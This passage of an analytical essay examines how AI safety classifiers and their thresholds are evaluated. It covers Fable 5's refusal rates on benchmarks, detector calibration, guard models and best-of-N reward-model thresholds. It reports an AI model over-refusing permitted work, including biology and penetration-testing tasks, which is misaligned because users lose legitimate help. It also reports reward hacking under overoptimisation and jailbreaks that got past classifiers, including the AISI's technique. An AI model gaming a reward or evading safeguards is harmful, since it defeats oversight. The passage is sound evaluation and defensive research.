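Anthropic also tested whether the new classifiers still caught attacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught so many of the harmful examples that the company described the test as fully saturated. This is reassuring about ordinary harmful requests, but scores this close to the maximum leave no room to measure whether the wider margin helped.

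### Counting the questions Fable 5 did not answer

Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because refusals were so common (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, and did the same for Fable 5.1 (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

| Test | Model | Fallback answers accepted | Refusals marked as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
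| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Legal Research Bench | Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | 54.33% |

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions that specialists can answer and most other people can't. Fable 5 ranked second on Vals AI's list with fallback answers and 94th without them. Mythos 5, the same model without the safety classifiers, got 94.1% in Anthropic's own test. If Fable 5 was about as accurate on the questions it answered, it answered 59% and refused 41%. Opus 4.8, which supplied the fallback answers, must then have got about 92% of the refused questions right. The fallback score is high because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at these questions as Fable 5. Anthropic considers the test saturated and plans to drop it.

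The ranking also swung so far because strong models have similar scores near the top of an easy test, so a small difference in score moves a model many places. By October the same score of 93.18% ranked tenth out of 138 models.

Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall index, because few of its tasks involve biology or hacking. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 5 points, and doing so reduced that lead by 0.22. Vals AI's conclusion that Fable 5 was the best model overall holds whether or not refusals count as failures, but the model's second place in graduate science holds under only one of those rules.

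On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 needed the fallback on 195 of the 262 tasks, or 74%. The two published scores are 23%, which counts all 60 tasks solved, and 11%, which counts only the 28 solved without the fallback. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 42% of the 67 tasks it handled alone, while the tasks that involved the fallback succeeded only 16% of the time. A reader could accurately quote 42%, 23% or 11% for the same model, depending on how fallback tasks are counted. SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. If the tasks are what the name suggests, most of them resemble the log analysis and incident response that Anthropic lists as benign, and most of the fallbacks would be false positives.

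The 42% measures how well the model does on tasks it accepts, which may be easier than the ones it refuses. Agents' Last Exam handles this well by comparing other models on the same accepted tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of those, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on tasks that the classifiers diverted was 17.6%, and the combined score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. A mix of 65% accepted and 35% diverted tasks would give 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so the evaluators must have weighted or counted tasks differently somewhere, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead with either combined score.

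Accepting fallback answers measures what people get from Anthropic's apps, which switch to the fallback automatically. Marking refusals as failures measures what developers get from the API, which has no automatic fallback by default. A purchaser should therefore use the rule that matches the product being bought. The failure rule is still harsh in treating a refusal like a wrong answer, because a refusal comes with a reason and a program can retry the question elsewhere, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

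Mythos 5's scores show what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers. Anthropic uses them to assess danger because they indicate what an attacker would gain by getting past the classifiers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the whole gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 comes from the 20.9% of attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8, the fallback lowered the success rate on those attempts by about 18 points, far more than the 5-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 across the full test. Some of this difference may be noise. The classifiers may also tend to trigger on tasks where the stronger model has the biggest advantage, or a model may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task.

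Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, which put Fable 5 first at 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. If the 8% of tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 contributed to the index in proportion to their number, marking them as failures would lower Fable 5 to about 59.7, level with GPT-5.5 and behind second-placed Opus 4.8. The index combines ten tests with different scales, so the true figure could be a few points higher or lower, but the lead is small enough that the counting rule could change which model ranks first. Fable 5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, is safer. It scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, and fell back on 9% of questions. If Opus 4.8 got those right at its usual rate, marking them as failures would lower Fable 5's score by about 4 points and leave it in front.

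*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards make it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because a score without classifiers describes a model the public cannot use and a score with them describes a system that keeps changing. The second reason is overstated, since a score with classifiers is usable if it comes with a date, a counting rule and the share of tasks that fell back. Vals AI published nearly all of that for Fable 5.1. But scores from June and September should be compared with caution, even if the model's weights have not changed. In June Anthropic gave Fable 5 no score on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers blocked that kind of task, and in September it listed a score of 86.3%.

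### Reasons for a wide margin, and who pays for it

Anthropic defends the margin on the grounds that missing a dangerous request could do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. It found in its assessments that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it judged that one such misuse could be catastrophic, whereas Opus gives a competent answer to a wrongly blocked question. It also argues that without broad filters it would have had to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it built better ones. This second argument is good for the millions of people who never ask about biology. It also has some force for biologists, who were no worse off with Opus 4.8 than on the day before the release.

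The harder problem is that the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present the same work as ordinary research, and Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to do this. Legitimate and malicious requests then get similar scores however good the classifier is, and no threshold separates them. Knowing who is asking would help. Anthropic's verification programmes for life scientists and security professionals use this information, in effect giving vetted users a different boundary from everyone else's. Fable blocks penetration testers' ordinary work by design until such a programme covers them, and Anthropic directs them to apply for verified access to an Opus model.

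The evidence that the safeguards stop attacks is fairly strong. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short offensive tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts on similar defences and produced two successes, both on simpler tasks, and no general method of attack. The UK's AI Security Institute was more successful, finding a technique within hours that worked on single questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one.

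None of these tests isolates the effect of the margin. Fable 5's classifiers differ from Opus 4.8's in training and coverage as well as in how cautiously Anthropic set them, so the margin might explain much or little of the fall from 57% to 5%. Anthropic could find out by running the same attacks with a narrower margin and publishing the attack success rate and the share of benign requests blocked at each setting. This looks feasible, since Anthropic says it can adjust the margin's size. The National Physical Laboratory ran the same kind of test on police face search.

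Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the classifiers' interventions. LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, has made the most detailed complaint. On the day Fable 5.1 was released, after the August improvement, LatchBio ran it through 10,552 attempts at its benchmark tasks. Fable 5.1 refused all the long tasks and answered 7 of 100 on a test about developing treatments.

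LatchBio found Fable 5's reasoning better than Opus 5's on the questions it answered. For instance, Fable 5 corrected for repeated samples from the same patients, while Opus 5 treated them as independent. But LatchBio could not quantify the improvement, because few tasks were left to compare and they differed in difficulty from the refused ones. Refusals depended more on a question's subject than on its danger. The classifiers nearly always blocked work on how viruses evade immunity, as intended. They also blocked the interpretation of human genomes, such as how a person's variants affect their response to a drug, but allowed every question about mice and zebrafish. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the analysis had begun, typically after four commands, so the user had already paid for an unfinished analysis.

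The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that passes tasks and tools to the model. On one of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time under a harness called Pi and 16.8% under Anthropic's own Claude Code, with the same questions. Opus 5 did the opposite, refusing more often under Claude Code on every test outside biosecurity. The threefold difference for Fable 5.1 is about as large as the one Anthropic reported for cybersecurity after months of work on its classifiers. It suggests that a boundary tuned on one kind of traffic can produce quite different refusal rates on another.

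## Jailbreak detectors: thresholds set on one kind of prompt and used on another

Outsiders can't tell why Fable 5.1's refusal rate depended so heavily on the harness, because Anthropic doesn't publish its classifiers' scores. Researchers who attach jailbreak detectors to open models have the scores, so they can set a threshold, change the prompts and measure how the detector's decisions change.

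To set a threshold, an operator runs the detector on a collection of benign prompts and takes the score that only a small share of them exceed, usually 5% or 1%. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, the threshold sits just below the tenth-highest score. In symbols,

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where C is the set of benign prompts (the calibration data), s(x) is the detector's score for prompt x, α is the target false positive rate, and Q is the value below which a share 1 − α of the scores lie.

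This calculation uses no attacks, so it doesn't determine how many attacks the detector will catch. It sets only the false positive rate, and only for prompts like those in C. The operator has to measure the false positive rate on any other traffic, called the realised rate.

### Curated prompts and real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal state as it processes a prompt. MTK compares that state, layer by layer, with the states produced by a set of benign and malicious examples. GradSafe makes a similar comparison with gradients, the adjustments that training on the prompt would make to the model's weights. HiddenDetect scores the prompt by patterns in the hidden states, and the fourth detector is a linear probe they trained on the model's activations. As a baseline, they added a perplexity filter, which uses only the text and flags unusually improbable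 wording. They ran all five on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against 12 families of published jailbreaks, including AutoDAN, DrAttack, PAIR, SAA and Zulu.

Each threshold was set to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. The same thresholds were then applied to benign prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that real people sent to chatbots. On ToxicChat, MTK's actual false positive rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. At those rates, a service that expected to interrupt 50,000 of every million benign requests would interrupt between 116,000 and 272,000.

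The other detectors fared as follows. Each range covers the four models, and the attack figures average the 12 families.

| Detector | Realised false positive rate on ToxicChat (target 5%) | Attacks caught, threshold from Dolly | Attacks caught, threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 77–95% | 40–71% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 74–86% | 35–70% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 4–77% | 9–53% |
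| Perplexity filter | 12.2–17.4% | 23–36% | 12–25% |

The last column shows how recalibrating on real prompts affects detection. GradSafe on Mistral caught 75% of attacks with the Dolly threshold, but it also flagged 30% of real users' benign prompts. With a threshold from ToxicChat, it caught 35%. Both detection rates are correct measurements, but reporting the 75% beside a "5% target" would mislead readers because the detector's false positive rate was actually 30%. After recalibration, MTK caught between 55% and 74% of attacks. Only HiddenDetect on Mistral, which had been flagging too little real traffic, improved, with its detection rate rising from 4% to 9%.

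Chance explains little of this. A threshold set on only 200 prompts can give a rate of about 9% by chance when the target is 5%, but most of the realised rates were higher still, and MTK did better with equally small samples of ToxicChat. The kind of prompt seems to matter most. MTK and the probe also had Dolly prompts among their own benign examples, so other Dolly prompts got unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. This doesn't fully explain the high rates, because the perplexity filter has no such examples and its rate was still two to three times the target. On WildChat, thresholds set on Dolly gave rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not exactly.

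Other detectors have the same problem. *SALLIE* (2026), which covers attacks in text and images, capped false positives at 0.1% on validation data, but one version then wrongly flagged 6% of the benign text in the test. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* used a threshold so strict that it flagged none of 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The strict threshold had also cut the number of real problems caught in the first model's replies from 11 of 19 to one, so the operator would have missed more real problems without getting the low false positive rate.

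### A high AUROC and a missed family

A detector can have a high AUROC on one family of attacks and still miss nearly all of them. AUROC is the share of benign prompts that an attack outscores, averaged over the attacks. At a 5% false positive target, the detector catches an attack only if the attack outscores 95% of benign prompts. If every attack in a family outscores exactly 94% of them, the AUROC is 0.94 and the detector catches none. In general, at a false positive target of α, the AUROC can be as high as 1 − α with no attacks caught, which is 0.95 at a 5% target and 0.99 at 1%.

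MTK came close to this on the SAA family. On Llama-2 its AUROC for SAA was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of the attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues moved the threshold, detection rose to 100% and the realised false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 wrong flags to 38 on 500 benign prompts. On Llama-3 the AUROC was 0.918, but MTK caught only one SAA prompt in 500. It would have caught about 63% if the scores of benign and attack prompts had followed bell curves of equal width.

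The released SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so they might have been unrepresentative. The researchers therefore built 850 more from different requests, and MTK still caught only 11% on Llama-2 and under 1% on Llama-3. On Mistral, MTK caught about one in nine AutoDAN prompts and one in eight DrAttack prompts, although its AUROC was about 0.93 for both. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a model, at least one sizeable family of prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate under 20%.

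A stricter false positive target also changes which detector is better. On Llama-3, MTK caught 74% of attacks and the linear probe 68% at a 5% target, but at 1% MTK caught 17% and the probe 42%. The order flipped on Mistral too. AUROC favours MTK on both models, which is right at one target and wrong at the other. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter had an average AUROC of 0.574, not far above guessing, against 0.935 for MTK, yet at the 1% target it caught 17% of attacks and MTK 12.5%. The filter gives extremely high scores to the attacks it can recognise (it caught every SAA prompt) and is nearly useless on the rest, so it can do relatively well at a low false positive target despite its low AUROC.

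These detection rates are a limited measure of harm. The attacks were published prompts that nobody had adapted to get past the detectors, so a determined attacker could do better. A prompt that gets past a detector also doesn't always produce a dangerous response. When the researchers read 40 model responses that an automated benchmark had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

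### Changing the reference examples

MTK's scores depend on its bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new banks at random and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, though overall AUROC stayed fairly stable. They also ran the released software with 50 random seeds. The seed MTK's developers had chosen for each model ranked first of the 50 by average AUROC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from those seeds are close to the best the method produces, so a buyer should expect lower scores.

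They then replaced 200 of the bank's 800 malicious examples with prompts resembling SAA. Detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100% on Llama-3 and from about 1% to 100% on Vicuna. Using 200 ordinary malicious prompts as the replacements instead left both rates almost unchanged, so the resemblance to SAA caused the increase. The threshold was reset to 5% after each replacement.

The improvement came with a drop in the average detection rate for the other 11 families, from 79% to 73% on Llama-3 and from 56% to 49% on Vicuna. On Mistral, the change reduced detection of SAA itself from 44% to 32%, and of the other families from 47% to under 10%. A team that patched its detector after an SAA attack and then retested only on SAA would have seen a large improvement on Llama-3 and missed the drop for the other families.

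### Guard models and the customary 0.5

Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually come with a threshold of 0.5 on the probability of "unsafe". *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) tested other thresholds on a human-checked test set in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. Results for Gemma-3 27B, a general model prompted to classify the text, barely changed with the threshold, and it flagged too much text as unsafe at every setting. Comparing the three models at 0.5 would therefore understate how well the two guard models can perform, while barely changing the result for the general model.

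The best threshold also varies with the data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested every threshold from 0.05 to 0.95 for a small, low-compute classifier and found the highest F1 at 0.33, 0.38 and 0.15 on three datasets. On the second dataset the highest F1 was only 0.256, and changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that ranks the cases badly.

This doesn't mean operators should set guard models to 0.1, because F1 depends on the base rate and most of this benchmark has roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful items. For the invented filter in the opening section, the threshold with the best F1 is about 1.45 when half the requests are harmful and about 3.35 when one in a thousand is. A low threshold that does best on a balanced test could cause too many false alarms in a real service. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), guard models that developers have since built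 for the region wrongly flag between 24% and 29% of harmless responses on the benchmark's general questions. The 8-billion-parameter version ranks responses better than the 4-billion one but has a slightly lower F1, probably because its default threshold lets through fewer harmless responses.

Some guard models give scores so close to zero or one that moving the threshold changes little. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall (its true positive rate). Tasawong and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Guard models mostly gave very high or very low scores to items that annotators had marked as sensitive, meaning neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful,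 so moving the threshold wouldn't pick out the doubtful cases for a person to check.

### The wording of the classifier's prompt

Instead of training a classifier, an operator can ask a general model whether an input is safe and use the probability of the answer "unsafe" as the score. The score can then depend on how the question is worded. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, wrote 15 versions of the question for seven models that accept images and text, all asking for the same judgement with the same two labels. The standard deviation of an input's score across the versions averaged between 0.16 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, an input with an average score of 0.6 could easily be accepted under one wording and rejected under another. The models also made more mistakes on the inputs whose scores varied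 most.

The choice of wording affects detection even when the false positive rate hardly changes. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one benchmark's training data, then applied them to its test data. The wording with the best probability estimates caught 17% of unsafe inputs, and the wording they had picked for detection at the 5% target caught 31%. The actual false positive rates were 5.4% and 5.9%. When they applied the same thresholds to a second benchmark, the false positive rates rose to between 16% and 17%.

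Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings gave better probability estimates than the best single wording in 13 of 14 comparisons, but required 15 queries per input. Three queries gave 60% of the improvement over a typical wording. Averaging did not lower the false positive rate on the second benchmark, which was 17.4%. Fitting the probabilities to labelled data didn't lower it either, with rates of 17.4% and 19.5% on that benchmark afterwards.

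*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests whether a model errs mainly by flagging too much or by missing too much. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign content, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful content. Rewording the instructions for four models on three benchmarks left the direction of the error unchanged in 11 of 12 cases, but Weng and colleagues point out that false alarm rates moved by up to 48 percentage points. A false alarm rate measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another. Swapping the letters that stood for the two answers changed the direction more often, reversing it in four cases, all involving OLMo-2-7B or Gemma-2-9B.

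### Resetting the threshold

Resetting the threshold on benign prompts from the traffic the detector will meet corrects the false positive rate, as the recalibrated detectors above show, but operators need to repeat this when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes to language models, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, and then replaced each model with an updated release without changing the probe or threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any comparison.

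Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect, which is more worrying. The false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its previous value, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. An operator who tracked only complaints about wrongful blocks would have seen the improvement and missed the drop in detection.

A check based on AUROC flagged 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved. A better check uses only the benign prompts from the original calibration and needs no new labels. The operator rescores these prompts with the updated model and estimates the new false positive rate from the mean and spread of the scores. This check flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. Resetting the threshold on the same prompts brought the false positive rate back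 to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold on stored prompts works only if those prompts are clean and representative. If they came from a curated set, the reset restores the target false-positive rate on curated prompts but not on real traffic. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push it above nearly all the others. Shire and Kim tested this, and the reset detector caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Attacks in real traffic can also raise the threshold by accident. The effect is small at one attack per thousand requests, but an operator who recalibrates on unfiltered traffic during a wave of attacks will set the threshold high enough to let them through.

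Conformal calibration sets the threshold more cautiously to allow for the limited number of calibration prompts. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied it to phishing detection. For Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. The guarantee on the false positive rate holds only if future legitimate emails resemble the calibration ones, so the method doesn't solve the problem of setting a threshold on one kind of traffic and using it on another. The scores in the test took only 10 or 11 distinct values, so any method would have had few operating points to choose from.

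Temperature scaling makes a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, but it doesn't fix a threshold set on a different kind of prompt. It divides the log-odds of each score by a constant, so a score of 0.5, which has log-odds of zero, stays at 0.5. Hu found that scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 and changed no decisions. An operator using a threshold other than 0.5 has to convert it as well to keep the same decisions. Hu's constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.56, so a filter that still blocked only above 0.9 would let through much more than before.

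### Noticing that traffic has changed

An operator can't reset a threshold in time without knowing that the traffic has changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample and measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

$$D=\max_x\,\big|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\big|$$

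The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold. In 800 simulated runs with four classifiers, it detected the change in 87%, and detection took about 40 requests on average with the 100-score window. The runs switched abruptly from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones, a much bigger change than most services will see. In a separate simulation, Leong mixed harmful prompts into benign traffic at a steady rate, and the monitor reached an 80% detection rate only when they made up 20% of requests. Two methods that accumulate small deviations could detect harmful prompts at 4% of requests, but only after more than 900 requests. A 4% share is still 40 times the base rate in the invented service.

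The alarm's threshold has the same weakness as the detector's. It went off falsely 4.3% of the time on the kind of benign prompts Leong had calibrated it with, but 23.4% of the time on a benign mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. Creative writing caused most of the false alarms on the mixture. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered the mixture's rate to 2.6%.

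Leong also tried to adjust the classifier automatically after an alarm by giving more weight to the calibration examples that most resembled the new traffic. This barely helped three of the four classifiers. The method has to estimate how much more common each calibration example has become, and the old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every weight ended up at the minimum. Llama Guard's set of plausible labels included the right one 89% of the time before the arrival of harmful prompts reworded by another model. That rate then fell by 71.5 percentage points, and the adjustment recovered 1.5. Compressing the classifier's internal representation to 32 dimensions before reweighting recovered 33 points on a different test, which used jailbreaks from public databases. Leong's calibration examples were all benign and the new ones all harmful, which made the test severe.

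Adjusting a threshold may restore precision but leave the system handling far fewer requests itself. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on CLINC, a dataset in which some requests fall outside the system's scope. When such requests rose to 30% of traffic, the old threshold's precision fell to 75%. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but coverage, the share of requests the system handled itself, dropped to 45.5%. The problem is harder when the requests look the same but the right answers have changed, because unlabelled traffic doesn't reveal the change. With a 5% change of that kind, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system handled no requests itself. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks, and by then the system would already have handled the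 affected requests.

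## Choosing the best of several answers with a reward model

A reward model can compare several answers to the same prompt, whereas a jailbreak detector judges one prompt at a time. The best-of-N method returns the answer with the highest score, so it needs no threshold if the system always returns something. An operator who wants the system to return nothing when every answer is bad has to add a threshold, and reward-model scores are poorly suited to this because of how the models are trained.

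### Scores without a zero

A reward model usually starts as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard training. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. The reward model then learns to predict their choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

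$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that annotators choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices the annotators made.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves every prediction unchanged, and the annotators' choices cannot determine that constant. The constant can also differ between prompts, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. If two answers score 2 and 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the first passes. Adding 1 to both scores would make both pass, and subtracting 1 would make both fail, but the ranking would stay the same. A real reward model is a single network and is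 unlikely to learn a separate constant for each prompt, so its scores probably carry some information about absolute quality, though nothing in the training checks this.

The usual tests of reward models don't check it either. The most common measure is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, which the constant doesn't affect. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a harder test with 32 answers to each prompt, all marked right or wrong. To calculate AUROC, they rescaled the scores within each prompt so that the worst answer got 0 and the best got 1. They also discarded every prompt on which all 32 answers were wrong, since no reward model could pick a good one. Both choices make sense for a test of ranking, but they mean that a reward model could rank first without recognising when all the answers to a prompt are wrong.

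### Thirty-two tries at a bad answer

Suppose a prompt has no acceptable answer among those the model can produce, and each bad answer has a 2% chance of scoring above the threshold. With one try, the system returns a bad answer 2% of the time. With 32 independent tries, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{32}=0.48$$

If each bad answer independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 32 passes is 28%. To lower that chance to 2%, the operator would need a pass rate of about 0.06% per answer. If the scores of bad answers follow a normal distribution, that means raising the threshold from 2.05 to 3.22 standard deviations above their mean, since 2% of bad answers would pass at the lower threshold.

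*RSRCC* (2026), which uses best-of-N to build a set of descriptions of changes in remote-sensing images, presents the same formula as a reason to generate more candidates, because each extra one raises the chance that at least one clears the threshold. But the formula counts any candidate that clears the threshold, whether it is good or bad.

Independence is the worst case for a given average pass rate. If bad answers passed 20% of the time on one in ten hopeless prompts and never on the other nine, the average would still be 2%, but 32 tries would produce a bad answer on only about 10% of the prompts. On those weak prompts, though, failure would be almost certain. An operator who knows only the average can't tell this case from independence.

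Sampling more answers doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows this for a reward model that labels each answer right or wrong. As the number of answers N grows, the system almost always finds one labelled right, and the chance that it is correct levels off at the reward model's precision. This is given by the precision formula in the opening section, with the share of correct answers as the base rate. If 10% of answers are correct, and the reward model accepts 90% of those and 2% of the wrong ones, the chance levels off at 83%. On a harder prompt, where one answer in a thousand is correct, the same acceptance rates give 4%.

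False negatives lower the ceiling whenever the reward model also produces false positives. The paper concludes that false positives cap the result permanently while false negatives only slow the search down, but this is true only if there are no false positives. In the example with 10% correct answers, a reward model that passed only half of the correct ones would have a ceiling of 74%.

### When more candidates make the winner worse

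Extra candidates can also harm a system that has no threshold and returns the highest-scoring answer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made this point well known in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained other reward models on its preferences, and optimised answers to score well on those. The fixed model's scores for the answers rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Researchers have since explained much of why this happens.

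Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the average scores matter most, and correct answers usually have the higher average. With many candidates, both winners come from the far upper ends of their distributions, where the spread matters more. If wrong answers have more variable scores, the best wrong answer eventually overtakes the best correct one. For bell-curve scores, the two draw level at roughly

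$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. This is an approximation, and the best number of candidates isn't exactly n*. The formula is extremely sensitive to the spreads. With means one point apart, wrong answers whose standard deviation is 0.5 larger catch up at about 7 candidates. If it is 0.3 larger they need about 260, and if it is 0.2 larger, about 270,000.

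If the spreads are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, accuracy approaches 100% as candidates are added. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that the rise and decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. Yano and colleagues' equal-spread case is an exception, so the finding must hold only under certain conditions. In practice, the decline happens with as few as 32 candidates. On one set of programming problems, many of the reward models that Frick and colleagues tested picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

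Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop in time without knowing which answers are correct. The system fits two bell curves to the scores it has seen, treats the higher-scoring curve as the correct answers, and stops generating when it estimates that wrong answers are about to start getting the top scores. But if every answer to a prompt is wrong, the fit would still produce a higher-scoring curve, and the system would treat the answers in it as correct.

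The useful number of candidates also depends on how much the reward model has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human judgement. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best improvement grew very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates should rise roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A number of candidates that works well with one reward model may therefore be too high for one trained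 on less data.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that using several reward models together reduces the problem without eliminating it, and that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain because of the cost.

### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, deal with the missing zero by changing the question put to annotators. Alongside the answers, annotators get the option of rejecting them all. The model learns to predict their choices with

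$$P(\text{choose answer } i)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of rejecting everything. That option always has a score of zero, so the constant can no longer drift. If there is only one answer and its score is 0, an annotator is as likely to reject it as to accept it. The standard can vary by prompt, since people presumably tolerate more flaws in a poem than in a factual answer.

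An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had already let annotators mark both answers as invalid, but those cases were removed before training.

When rejections are rare, a team might rebalance the data so that they are as common as choices of either answer, but this makes the new zero inaccurate. Rho and Lee show that rebalancing shifts every score by a constant. Suppose annotators choose each of two answers 45% of the time and reject both 10% of the time. Rebalancing to a third each lowers all the scores by 1.5, and a threshold of zero then rejects many answers that annotators would have accepted.

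Rho and Lee define a false acceptance as a winning answer that scores above zero but is actually unacceptable. In their experiment, false acceptances rose from 104 with one answer per prompt to 210 with 32. The average quality of the chosen answers also rose, so generating more candidates improved the answers on average but let more unacceptable ones through.

Their remedy generates answers in batches and raises the threshold as the total grows. To set the thresholds, they generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and picked out the hard ones, on which the reward model accepted significantly fewer than 5%. They then chose the threshold for N answers so that a hard prompt would be no more likely to get something past it than a single answer would be to score above zero. In symbols, with F(r) for the share of hard-prompt scores at or below r,

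$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

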